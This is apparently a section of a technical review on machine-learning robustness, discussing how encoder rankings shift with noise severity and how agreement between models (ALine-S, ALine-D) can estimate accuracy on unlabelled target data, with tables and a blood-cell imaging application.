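The ranking of two encoders can also reverse as the same kind of shift grows stronger. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to handwritten digits in ten steps. They trained networks from scratch on clean images and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and over 20 methods meant to improve robustness. The table gives percentage accuracy at three noise levels for the three runs of each method that did best at the lowest of these levels. The levels are standard deviations on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

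| Network and method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |

CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at a noise level of 0.32 and more than ten points behind at 0.48. The two ResNet-50 methods are nearly tied at 0.32 but 22 points apart at 0.48. Choosing the best runs at 0.32 makes the later drops look somewhat larger, but that can hardly explain a fall from 78% to 48% in one step. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary training relies on small local details, which are very predictive until the noise covers them.

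A network that is robust to a strong shift is not always robust to a mild one. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled moderate noise well, but networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained only on upright ones.

The paper also tests linear probes on frozen encoders. On clean digits, a probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but at the lowest noise level it was over 40 points behind. With rotation, frozen encoders were slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at small angles and much better at large ones. On photographs of 15 bird species, encoders pretrained on ImageNet kept their accuracy better than CLIP as noise increased or resolution fell, and the gap widened with severity. But the photographs came from ImageNet, so the ImageNet encoders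 had already learned these categories from labelled examples.

Later evidence on real scanner changes is thin. Sharma and Tapadiva describe Matek as the smallest shift from Acevedo, Raabin as the next and MLL23 as the largest. With the linear probe, the regrets given earlier rise in that order, which suggests that source rankings become less useful as the shift grows. With 1-NN, however, regret was highest on Raabin. The ordering is also open to doubt, because MLL23 was the easiest target by the average macro-F1 of the 15 linear probes, at 0.56, compared with 0.52 for Matek and 0.35 for Raabin. Distance between datasets, loss of accuracy and changes in rank evidently measure different things.

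When a shift can be simulated, as blur and noise can, researchers can plot each encoder's accuracy at several severities. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on severity, which an average over severities can hide. But simulated shifts may not resemble the real one. For example, DinoBloom was hardly affected by artificial changes in stain colour but still did badly on MLL23.

### Agreement between models without target labels

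*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that when target images are unlabelled, the agreement between two models, meaning how often they give the same answer, can stand in for accuracy in many cases. The study compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts and transformed every accuracy and agreement rate with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. When source and target accuracy lay close to a line, source and target agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

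Their simpler estimator, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source images.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on source images and on target images.
3. Fit a line through the transformed agreements, Φ⁻¹(target) = a · Φ⁻¹(source) + b.
4. Estimate each model's target accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

If a is 0.8 and b is −0.3, for example, a model with 90% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of 77%.

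When its slope is positive, ALine-S always gives a higher estimate to a model with higher source accuracy, so it cannot change the source ranking. It predicts the models' accuracy under shift, and the quality of the fit indicates whether to trust that ranking.

A second version, ALine-D, can change the order because it uses each model's own agreements on target data. For models 1 and 2, with source accuracies S₁ and S₂ and unknown target accuracies T₁ and T₂, it assumes

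½[Φ⁻¹(T₁) + Φ⁻¹(T₂)] = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · (½[Φ⁻¹(S₁) + Φ⁻¹(S₂)] − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)).

Each pair of models gives one such equation, so three models are enough to solve for three target accuracies. The table compares ALine-D's average error, in percentage points, with the average error when the model's average confidence is used as the estimate.

| Target data | R², accuracy line | R², agreement line | Error, ALine-D | Error, average confidence |
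|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 2.89 |
| CIFAR-10.2, small photographs | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 8.23 |
| Camelyon17, lymph nodes | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 13.30 |
| iWildCam, camera traps | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 4.46 |

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, accuracy did not follow a line closely, and a user without target labels could have detected this from the poor fit of the agreement line. Even an error of four or five points is too large to rank encoders that differ by one or two. Baek and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.995 between estimated and true accuracy, but they computed it across image corruptions for one network, not across encoders.

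The accuracy and agreement lines matched only for neural networks. For kNN, logistic regression and other classical classifiers on photographs with artificial fog, accuracy still followed a line, but the agreement line had a different slope and intercept. It was therefore unclear whether the method would work for a simple probe on a frozen network.

Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted many linear heads to one frozen CLIP encoder, varying the heads' random starting weights, the order of the training data, or the 10% subset of the data used for fitting. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the average error in predicted accuracy was 14.64% of the true accuracy when they varied the starting weights, 37.01% when they varied the data order, and 35.85% when they varied the subset. At a true accuracy of 60%, even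 the smallest of these errors is about nine percentage points.

Heads that differed only in the order or subset of their training data made the same mistakes on target images. They therefore agreed almost as often there as on source images, and the agreement line suggested that little accuracy had been lost. Random starting weights help only if training stops before the heads converge, because penalised logistic regression has a single best solution. Fully fitted heads would be identical whatever weights they started from, and would always agree.

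The method also failed on Camelyon17 with frozen CLIP. Combining several differently pretrained models worked for text classification and question answering. Saxena and colleagues warn that the linear trends may not hold for images, because encoders pretrained on different image collections can have the same source accuracy but different target accuracies. This warning applies to anyone ranking unrelated image encoders.

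Agreement between probes is informative only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If probes on two related encoders both label most lymphocytes as neutrophils, they agree but are wrong. Two probes that label every cell a neutrophil agree completely, yet they are 80% accurate on a sample with 80% neutrophils and only 20% accurate on a balanced sample of five cell types. A user can guard against this by comparing encoders from different families and checking that no class is predicted more often than is plausible for the patients.

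Comparing a probe with a trusted reference has a similar limit. Ying and colleagues show that their similarity measure is less closely related to AUROC when the target classes are poorly separated. If the best possible linear probe separates the class averages by only one standard deviation, its AUROC is 0.76, so a source-fitted probe that matches it perfectly has a similarity of 1 but an AUROC of only 0.76. On an easy task, a similarity of 1 means an AUROC close to 1. In simulations with weakly separated classes, a single line fitted to all tasks explained only 67% of the variance in AUROC, although each task followed its own line.
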